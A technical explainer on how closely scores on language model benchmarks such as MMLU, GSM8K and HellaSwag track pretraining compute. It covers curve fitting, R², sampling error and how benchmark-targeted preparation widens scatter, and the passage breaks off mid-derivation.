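# Which language model benchmarks track training compute closely and which scatter widely

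## The benchmarks, training compute and the fitted curve

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. More compute allows for a larger model, more training text or both, and scores tend to rise with it. Scores on some benchmarks track compute closely, while on others two models trained with the same compute can have very different scores.

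Researchers usually compare benchmark scores with training compute on a scatter plot. Each point is one model, with its score on the vertical axis and its training compute on the horizontal axis. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each unit to the right multiplies compute by ten. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, drew such a plot for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and marked older and newer models separately. High scores appear only beyond a certain amount of compute, and newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. Compute alone therefore gives a rough prediction of a model's MMLU score, and adding the model's age improves the prediction.

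Few benchmarks test only factual recall or only multi-step reasoning. This makes it hard to apply a common explanation for why some benchmarks track compute more closely than others, which is that recall improves steadily with compute while reasoning depends more on the recipe, meaning the data, architecture and tuning that a developer chose.

### What the benchmarks contain

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of exam and practice questions that students collected in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Another gives a patient's blood values after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged vessel explains them. Each question has four lettered options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest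 probability. Most of the test is recall, but some subjects rely heavily on calculation, including nine of the ten on which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did worst. GPT-3 could complete the rule for the order of operations but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

HellaSwag requires hardly any specialist knowledge. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took short scenes from video captions and how-to articles and offered four continuations of each. In one scene, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to bathe it, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that fooled a classifier. People get 95.6% right. Evaluators now commonly compare the probabilities that a model gives to the four ending texts (the cloze format) instead of asking for a letter (the multiple-choice format),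 which makes the test closely resemble pretraining.

ARC consists of 7,787 science questions for pupils in grades 3 to 9. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two simple programs on them, one that searched a web corpus for a matching sentence and one that counted which words occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set. The question of what a barometer measures is easy because many web pages give the answer. The question of which mineral property can be judged by eye (luster, not mass, weight or hardness) is in the Challenge Set because few pages state the answer directly. The facts are still elementary, so the Challenge Set tests recall plus a short inference.

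GSM8K, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is a set of school word problems that each take a chain of two to eight basic arithmetic steps. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, the guests drink varying numbers of cans, and the model must work out how many remain. The model writes out its working, but only the final number counts, so one mistake along the way usually makes the whole answer wrong. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer without any working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing rarely succeeds. Always giving the most common answer scores 2.6%, according to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

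BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is the most varied of the older tests. Its 23 tasks were ones on which, at the time of selection, no language model had beaten the average human rater (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). In one task, Alice, Bob and Claire swap coloured balls several times and the model must work out who holds which. In others, it picks the sarcastic sentence out of a pair or recommends a film similar to four others. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven broad skills in the set, including humour, arithmetic and knowledge of world events, and reports that most items need only a few reasoning steps. Eight of the 23 tasks have just two possible answers, so the floor, the score from guessing, is rather high. Based on the numbers of options given in *Lion* (2023), guessing would score an average of about 30%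 on the multiple-choice tasks, or about 25% across all tasks if those with free answers count as zero.

Newer or harder tests have joined these. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, judged the original MMLU to be mostly a test of knowledge, partly because most models did better on it when they answered immediately than when they reasoned in writing first. MMLU-Pro drops easy and faulty questions, adds harder ones and offers up to ten options per question. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on it by 19%. Missing subject knowledge still accounted for 35% of 120 errors by GPT-4o, compared with 39% for flawed reasoning and 12% for miscalculation.

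GPQA has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. In MuSR, the model must piece together the solution to a story of about a thousand words, such as a murder mystery. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. TriviaQA is the closest to a test of pure recall. It has short factual questions, such as "Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?", with no answer options.

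| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as correct | Floor | Leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 in the test set | right letter of four | 25% | recall, with some calculation |
| HellaSwag | 10,000 in the test set | right ending of four | 25% | everyday plausibility |
| ARC | 1,172 Challenge and 2,376 Easy in the test sets | right option, usually of four | about 25% | elementary facts; short inferences in the Challenge Set |
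| GSM8K | about 1,000 in the test set | right final number | near 0 | chained steps |
| BBH | 6,511 | right option or exact answer | 25–30% | chained steps in many tasks, language and facts in others |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | right option of up to ten | about 11% | recall and chained steps |
| GPQA | 448 | right option of four | 25% | recall and chained steps |
| MATH Level 5 | about 1,300 | right final answer | near 0 | chained steps |
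| MuSR | 756 | right option of two to five | roughly 35% | chained steps over a long text |
| IFEval | 541 | response passes the program's checks | low | obeying instructions |
| TriviaQA | about 95,000 in all | exact match with a short answer | near 0 | recall |

### Estimating training compute

Nearly every compute figure in this field comes from one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

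Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. The pass back through the network, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the largest, the formula gives 6 × 17 billion × 350 billion, or about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 22.6 on the logarithmic axis.

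The formula ignores some operations inside the network that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. It also leaves out post-training (instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning), which can change scores a great deal. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) treats reinforcement learning compute separately and gives it its own curve. The estimate also excludes the compute another model used to write training data and the compute a model uses when it reasons at length before answering.

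Models with the same training compute can also score differently if they split it differently between size and data. A model half as large uses the same compute if it trains on twice as many tokens. Krajewski and colleagues could use compute alone only while they held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. When they let the ratio vary, they needed separate terms for parameters and tokens.

The formula requires both numbers, which the developers of the strongest models rarely publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. A pooled fit, one curve through models from many developers, therefore relies on open-weight models (those that anyone can download), whose makers often state both figures, and on outside estimates such as those of the research group Epoch AI. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the model's point sideways by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which looks just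 like scatter in the scores where the curve is steep.

### The curve through the points

Let x be log₁₀ of training compute. The usual choice is a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling:

score(x) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here m is the point on the axis at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose an invented benchmark has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, m = 23 and k = 2. A model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs scores 26%, one with 10²² scores 33%, and the next three tenfold increases raise the score to 60%, 87% and 94%. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 27 points near the middle of the curve and 7 or fewer towards the ends. A benchmark's slope (points per tenfold increase) and span (the orders of magnitude between bottom and top) come from this curve, and its explained variance, R², measures how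 closely the models' scores fit it.

Kearns reports that David Owen compared candidate curves in 2024 and found that a logistic curve relating scale to score was the most accurate. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a logistic curve to HellaSwag scores, with the floor fixed at 25% and the ceiling estimated from the data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues explain the shape by supposing that scores rise roughly linearly with a model's general capability, except where a test is far too hard or far too easy. The logistic curve smooths the transitions between the linear rise and these two extremes.

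The floor can differ from the score expected from random guessing. Krajewski and colleagues measured it by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Some benchmarks stay at the floor over a wide range of compute. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), scores on WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, still averaged 50.8% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, while eight other benchmarks had been rising since 6 × 10¹⁸. WinoGrande scores in that range can't be used to predict how steeply they will rise with more compute.

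Faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems are broken. MMLU has more faults. Expert reviewers working for Wang and colleagues found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions among the MMLU items they checked. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models still scored 86 or 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of that plateau to the faults. If an analyst had fixed the ceiling at 100%, the curve would have kept predicting gains that no model could achieve.

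A simpler curve is flat and then straight:

score(x) = floor + b × max(0, x − e)

The score stays at the floor below e and rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute above e. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* uses a curve of this shape to locate where scores start to rise above the floor. The curve has one parameter fewer than the logistic, which helps when data are scarce. It has no ceiling, so it only suits models whose scores are not yet close to the maximum.

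Extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic axis can also produce large errors. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fitted a line to GPT-3 models of several sizes, all fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems, and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80%. They called the extrapolation naive, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have since passed 80%. Better training recipes account for much of the error, and fitting a different curve would not have prevented that part.

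There is a theoretical reason to expect an S. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the regularity that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of compute. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, L = A × C^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants. The loss is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is exp(−L). Suppose that an answer needs T correct tokens in a row and that each is an independent draw. Then

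accuracy = exp(−L)^T = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve when plotted against log C, an asymmetric S that is steepest at 37% accuracy and approaches the top more slowly than it leaves the bottom. A longer answer (larger T) requires a lower loss per token for the same accuracy, which shifts the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the loss takes roughly 90 times the compute, so doubling the answer length would require about 90 times the compute to reach any given score.

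But that exponent makes the curve rise too gently. It corresponds to an α of about 0.15, which would limit the gain from a tenfold increase in compute to about 10 points on a test with a 25% floor. GPT-3's MMLU score rose 18 points, from 26.0% to 43.9%, between its versions with 13 and 175 billion parameters. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger version used about 13 times the compute. Tokens in an answer are also not independent draws, and picking a letter differs from writing out a solution. The argument explains why the curve bends better than it predicts how steep the curve will be.

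Krajewski and colleagues reached the same formula from the data. Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag curved upwards at low compute and flattened at high compute, a shape that a power law for the logarithm of accuracy can fit but a plain power law cannot. They corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and fitted A and α separately for each benchmark. Across twelve benchmarks, the curves predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within two percentage points on average, though all those models shared the same training recipe.

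Other researchers first predict the loss from parameters and tokens, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) does this for MMLU. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) needed a separate curve for each training dataset, rather than one per benchmark, because the relation between loss and accuracy varied so much with the choice and filtering of the data. A pooled fit uses the same curve for all the datasets.

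## How explained variance, slope and span are calculated

In a pooled fit, most models lie above or below the curve. A model's residual is its vertical distance from the curve, so a model that scores 67% where the curve is at 62% has a residual of 5 points. Explained variance, slope, span and scatter in compute terms summarise the curve and the residuals in different ways, and can rank the same benchmarks differently.

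### Explained variance and scatter in compute terms

On the rising part of the curve, a straight line is usually a good approximation:

score = a + b × x + residual

As before, x is log₁₀ of training compute, b is the slope, and a sets the height of the line. Let s be the standard deviation of x among the models in the sample, and σ the standard deviation of the residuals, which is roughly the size of a typical residual. The value of s is about 1 for models spread evenly over 3.5 orders of magnitude, and about 0.5 for models spread evenly over half that range.

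A least-squares line leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with x. The variance of the scores is therefore the sum of b²s², which comes from differences in compute, and σ², which does not. R² is the share that comes from compute:

R² = b²s² / (b²s² + σ²)

Suppose a benchmark, A, has a slope of 15 points and a typical residual of 5 points. With s = 1, R² is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. If an analyst drops the smallest and largest models, so that s halves but the slope and typical residual stay the same, b²s² falls to 56.25 and R² falls to 0.69.

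| Invented benchmark | Slope b | Residual σ | Spread s | R² | Scatter in compute terms σ/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide sample of models | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| A, narrow sample of models | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015) derive the same formula and, for this reason, warn against comparing R² across data sets. They also object to the word "explained". Predicting compute from scores gives the same R² as predicting scores from compute, so a high R² can't establish that one causes the other.

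Dividing σ by b converts the typical residual into orders of magnitude of compute. For benchmark A the result is 0.33, a factor of about 2.2, so a model one typical residual above the line scores as high as the line predicts for a model with about 2.2 times its compute. For benchmark B the result is 0.40, a factor of 2.5. Testing A on the narrow sample and B on the wide one would give a lower R² for A, even though A scatters less when measured in compute.

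If d stands for σ/b, the formula becomes R² = 1 / (1 + (d/s)²). Ranking two benchmarks by R² and by d can give different orders only if they were tested on different models, because benchmarks tested on the same models share the same s. Solving for d gives d = s × √(1/R² − 1), so an R² of 0.80 corresponds to a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude if s is 1, but only 0.25 if s is 0.5. Residuals in points can be misleading too. Benchmark C has the smallest residuals of the three, but its slope is so shallow that they correspond to a factor of four in compute.

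R² can be high even when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. The Carnegie Mellon notes include a simulation in which the true curve falls and then rises, yet a straight line through the points has an R² of 0.745. Scaling curves have the same problem. If scores lie exactly on a logistic curve with k = 2 and its midpoint at 10²³ FLOPs, and the models are spread evenly from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶, a straight line has an R² of 0.93 even though the curve is nearly flat at both ends.

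### Slope and span of a logistic curve

When a sample covers more than the rising part, the slope changes along the curve and the analyst needs the logistic formula. Let f be the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling that a model has reached:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Solving for x gives x − m = ln(f / (1 − f)) / k. At f = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, or 2.197, and at f = 0.1 it is −2.197. The distance between those two points is the span:

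span = 2 × 2.197 / k = 4.39 / k

The slope at any point is the derivative of the score, (ceiling − floor) × k × f × (1 − f). The product f × (1 − f) is largest halfway up, where it equals 1/4, so

maximum slope = (ceiling − floor) × k / 4

For a benchmark with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the span is the increase in compute that takes scores from 32% to 88%. With k = 1, the span is 4.39 orders of magnitude (about 25,000 times as much compute) and the maximum slope is 17.5 points per order of magnitude. With k = 2, the span is 2.20 orders of magnitude (about 160 times as much compute) and the maximum slope is 35 points per order of magnitude.

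The maximum slope applies only at the midpoint. With k = 2, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond it adds only the 27 points calculated earlier, because the curve flattens on the way. The average slope over the whole span is 25 points per tenfold increase, so two analysts can report quite different slopes for the same curve. An analyst who uses natural logarithms of compute will also get a k that is smaller by a factor of 2.3.

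Multiplying the two formulas gives span × maximum slope = 1.10 × (ceiling − floor). For a given floor and ceiling, a steeper benchmark therefore has a shorter span. When floors differ, a steeper benchmark can have a longer span. A test with free answers, a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 98% and k = 1 has a maximum slope of 24.5 points and a span of 4.39. A four-option test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and k = 1.3 has a lower maximum slope, 22.8 points, but a span of only 3.38. Scores on the free-answer test rise faster in points, but climbing from bottom to top takes an increase in compute about ten times as large. k depends largely on the mix of easy and hard questions.

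Scatter in compute terms also changes along the curve, because the residual is divided by the local slope. On the 25–95% benchmark with k = 2, a 3-point residual corresponds to 0.09 orders of magnitude of compute at the midpoint, 0.24 at a score of 88%, and more than 1 at 93.6%. Values of σ/b are comparable only if they come from the rising part of the curve.

### What raises or lowers R²

Models at the floor can push R² in either direction. If every model in the sample is guessing, compute makes no difference to the scores and R² is close to zero. Mixing guessing models with better ones raises R². On the k = 2 benchmark, R² is 0.82 when models are spread evenly from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs and the typical residual is 8 points. Adding an equal number of models trained with 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, all scoring about 25% with residuals of 1 point, raises R² to 0.93. The better models scatter as much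 as before, but R² rises because the sample now contains a large gap in scores that any sensible curve fits, and because half of the residuals are tiny.

Differences between models shrink or vanish at a benchmark's ceiling. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its pretraining. Its accuracy on a random sample of 500 HellaSwag questions fluctuated without a consistent rise over the last 30% of training. They then picked questions to match the model's level and estimated its ability using each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Estimated ability kept rising to the end. This suggests that HellaSwag accuracy levels off before the underlying ability does, although any gain in accuracy would have been small because the last 30% of a run adds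 only 0.15 orders of magnitude of compute.

Random errors in the compute estimates lower both R² and the slope b, multiplying each by s² / (s² + e²), where e is the typical error in orders of magnitude. If e is 0.3, a factor of two, benchmark A's R² on the wide sample falls from 0.90 to 0.83, its slope falls from 15 to 13.8, and its scatter in compute terms rises from 0.33 to 0.48. On the narrow sample, R² falls further, from 0.69 to 0.51, because the same error is larger relative to the range of compute.

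The formula 6 × parameters × tokens ignores the compute used to compare each token with earlier ones, but this matters much less. According to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, these comparisons make up 16.8% of training compute for an ordinary model with 19 million parameters and 5.4% for one with 2.1 billion, on texts of 2,048 tokens. Leaving them out lowers the compute estimate by 0.08 orders of magnitude for the small model and 0.02 for the large one.

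Fine-tuned copies of one base model cause a different problem. They all have the same pretraining compute and usually similar residuals, so ten copies provide much less information than ten separately trained models. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, cites in its discussion of related measurements:

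design effect = 1 + ρ × (n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of models in a group and ρ is the correlation between their residuals. Suppose a sample of 200 models contains ten versions of each of 20 base models, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is then 8.2, so the 200 models provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. For benchmark A, the standard error of the slope would be about 1.0 point, but treating all the models as independent would give 0.35. A popular base model with a hundred copies can also shift the whole fitted curve towards its own scores.

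Statistical corrections for grouping need many groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, and reports that with only 11 to 20 models, the false positive rate of significance tests is 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%.

Adding variables to a least-squares regression also raises R², or at least never lowers it. If compute alone gives an R² of 0.69 across 20 models, six more variables unrelated to the scores would on average absorb a third of the remaining variance and raise R² to 0.79. Some added variables do help predict scores, as a model's age does for MMLU, but R² then measures how well compute and age together predict them. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of variables but not for the range of compute, as stated in Carnegie Mellon's notes. The better check is to predict the scores of models left out of the fit.

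### Sampling error

Part of every residual comes from the finite number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model that would get a fraction p of the whole pool right then has a standard error, on n independent questions, of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Sampling error is largest at p = 0.5. The last column below shows the share of residual variance it would account for, assuming a typical residual of 5 points. Because variances add, this share is the squared sampling error divided by the squared residual.

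| Benchmark | Questions | Error at a score of 50% | Error at a score of 90% | Share of residual variance at 50%, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | under 1% |
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | about 1.5 points | about 0.9 points | about 9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points | about 9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | 2.1 points | about 50% |

GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, has only 198 questions, so two models of equal ability can easily score 5 points apart. On MMLU, a residual of 5 points is twelve times the sampling error, so it must have another cause, such as the training data, the test format or a wrong compute estimate.

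These shares overstate how much sampling error adds to the scatter, because all the models answer the same questions. If the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond happen to be harder than the pool they represent, every score drops, which shifts the curve down but adds little scatter around it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. For models with similar scores, it found that the standard error of the difference between two scores was usually close to that of a single score. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 1.41 times as large. The part of the error specific to each model is then about 0.71 times the value from the formula. For GPQA Diamond at 50%, that is 2.5 points, which accounts for a quarter of the residual variance when σ is 5.

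The rest is largely randomness in the answers. A model that writes out its reasoning can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, for which Wang drew around 1,000 answers per question, the error from the choice of questions was less than half the error from the choice of answer. Averaging several attempts per question reduces the error from the choice of answer. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Evaluators often score HellaSwag and ARC by the probabilities of the answer options, which involves no random choice of answer.

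The formula can also understate the error, because it assumes independent questions and some tests ask many questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller calculated an error three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as GPQA Diamond. If a model gets every question wrong, for example, the formula gives an error of zero, however short the test.

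Training adds noise to benchmark scores that can't be estimated from the number of questions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise in a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model's ARC-Challenge score varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 versions saved during training, on the same questions. Across 30 benchmarks, those with more of this noise tended to have larger errors when the researchers predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. Noise accounted for 43% of the variation in those errors.

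### Benchmarks on which compute makes no visible difference

On some benchmarks, the scores of small models contain almost no information about compute. The October 2026 study of diffusion models screened eleven benchmarks for this problem and rejected three. The researchers trained ten kinds of model, one ordinary and nine diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. They then tested the best-sized model of each kind at each of five compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, a range of 1.2 orders of magnitude.

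Average scores on WinoGrande stayed at chance, so a fitted slope would be close to zero, and dividing the residuals by it would give an enormous, meaningless scatter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, average scores fell as compute rose. R² would be the same for this fall as for an equally steady rise, because its formula squares the slope.

In COPA, a model chooses which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Scores rose with compute, but COPA has only 100 questions, and the standard error of a single score was 4.8 points, compared with at most 2 points on each of the other benchmarks. In an average over COPA and the eight benchmarks that passed, COPA would have contributed about two thirds of the variance. Reducing its standard error to 1 point would take about 2,300 questions.

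The eight that passed differ widely in slope. These are the scores of the ordinary model at the lowest and highest budgets:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁰ FLOPs | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 16.6% | 30.8% | 11.6 |
| SciQ | science questions | 60.1% | 72.4% | 10.1 |
| HellaSwag | everyday plausibility | 28.9% | 40.1% | 9.2 |
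| ARC-Easy | elementary science | 35.1% | 42.9% | 6.4 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 61.1% | 67.7% | 5.4 |
| RACE | reading comprehension | 27.0% | 33.3% | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | science facts and their use | 26.2% | 30.2% | 3.3 |
| SIQA | social situations | 37.0% | 38.3% | 1.1 |

SIQA passed because the researchers averaged over ten kinds of model, which reduces the noise. It is nearly useless for a single model at this scale, because an error of 1 point on SIQA corresponds to almost an order of magnitude of compute, compared with about a tenth of an order of magnitude on HellaSwag.

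Harder tests have the same problem at higher budgets. Heineman and colleagues compared 25 models with about 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different corpus, using roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per model. They divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the noise between successive saved versions, and got ratios of 27.9 for TriviaQA, 11.8 for HellaSwag, 9.8 for MMLU, 6.6 for ARC-Challenge and only 1.2 for GSM8K. All 25 models had the same compute, so the large gaps on TriviaQA come from the training data and would appear as real scatter in a pooled fit. On GSM8K, the models were too weak for the data to make much difference to the score. The GSM8K ratio rose to 7.0 when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct solution instead of counting right answers, which shows that the models did differ in how close they were to solving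 the problems.

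## How preparation for the test and answer format change the fits

Two models with the same training compute can score differently on a benchmark because only one was prepared for that kind of question. In a fit that pools many models, these differences in preparation appear as scatter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such preparation "training on the test task." A developer might mix instructions and answers into the pretraining text, rewrite web pages as questions and answers, or choose between corpora by comparing the benchmark scores of trial models. None of these methods trains the model on the benchmark's own questions, so they differ from leakage, and the researchers regard them as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

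### The same fine-tuning for 56 models

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, including the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They only included models with a known number of training tokens and no mention of fine-tuning in their technical reports. By the usual formula, the models' training compute ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. The models date from March 2021 to June 2024, so the sample contains no later reasoning models.

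"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about that time begin to describe practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark results.

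The regression uses the flat-then-straight curve and adds a term for age:

score = floor + b × max(0, x − e) + θ × N + residual

As before, e is the point where scores start to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. The floor is fixed at the score from guessing.

The researchers tested the models as they were, then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. Each model was trained three times on its data, which added at most 0.2% to the number of training tokens, even for the models with the shortest pretraining.

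| Benchmark | Models tested | R² | Unexplained variance | Gap between newer and older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | as released | 0.943 | 5.7% | 7.3 points |
| MMLU | after the same fine-tuning | 0.989 | 1.1% | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | as released | 0.901 | 9.9% | 19.1 points |
| GSM8K | after the same fine-tuning | 0.958 | 4.2% | 0.5 points |

Fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the unexplained variance on MMLU and more than half on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared on both, and the remaining half-point difference on MMLU favours the older models. Older models gained far more from the tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it. Every Pythia model scored at chance before tuning, but afterwards the family followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ranked the models before and after tuning, the average model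 moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places on GSM8K.

Age is only a stand-in for preparation, and dividing the models in other ways works about as well. Models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K at equal compute. After tuning, both gaps shrank to about 1 point. When language replaces age in the first fit, R² is 0.951 on MMLU and 0.876 on GSM8K. Moving the cutoff date by two months either way still leaves gaps of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and 14.6 to 15.8 on GSM8K.

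Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately reproduced the gap between newer and older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, using one pass through the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models outscore older ones. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

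In another check, a classifier trained to tell older from newer models using only compute and score was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. When the older models had been fine-tuned on 64,000 training examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both.

The same treatment had a similar effect on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, raising R² from 0.950 to 0.983 on MMLU and from 0.841 to 0.929 on GSM8K. The advantage of newer models fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. This advantage was smaller than among base models even before the treatment, probably because instruction-tuning data usually include some benchmark-like questions.

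### What compute explains on its own

The R² values in the table measure how much of the variation in scores compute and age explain together, so compute alone would explain less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted scores to compute alone only for the older models, using a straight line, and repeated the fit at several stages of fine-tuning. They also used the flat-then-straight curve to estimate where scores start to rise at each stage.

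| Benchmark | Task examples seen | R² of a straight line | Compute at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 0.632 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 0.804 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 0.913 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 0.950 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.515 | 2.2 × 10²² |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 0.673 | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 0.783 | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 0.857 | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

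Among older models, training compute explains 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before tuning and 95% after tuning on 64,000 examples. Some of that improvement occurs because the smallest untuned models all score near the floor, which puts a bend in the curve that a straight line fits poorly. Tuning lowers the compute at which scores start to rise by 1.4 orders of magnitude on MMLU and 1.2 on GSM8K, so a straight line then fits most of the sample. A curve with a bend would have had an R² above 0.63 on MMLU even before tuning.

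The R² values above 0.9 from the fits with an age term may also be too high. In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the fine-tuned scores with a different formula that also included age and let the relation with compute change at 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. It gave an R² of 0.926 for MMLU and 0.763 for GSM8K, compared with 0.989 and 0.958 in the main fits. They don't explain the difference.

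A likely reason is that the main formula fixes the floor, whereas the appendix formula estimates an intercept. For a regression without an intercept, common statistical software measures variation from zero instead of from the average score. R² then becomes

R² from zero = 1 − (1 − R²) × SD² / (mean² + SD²)

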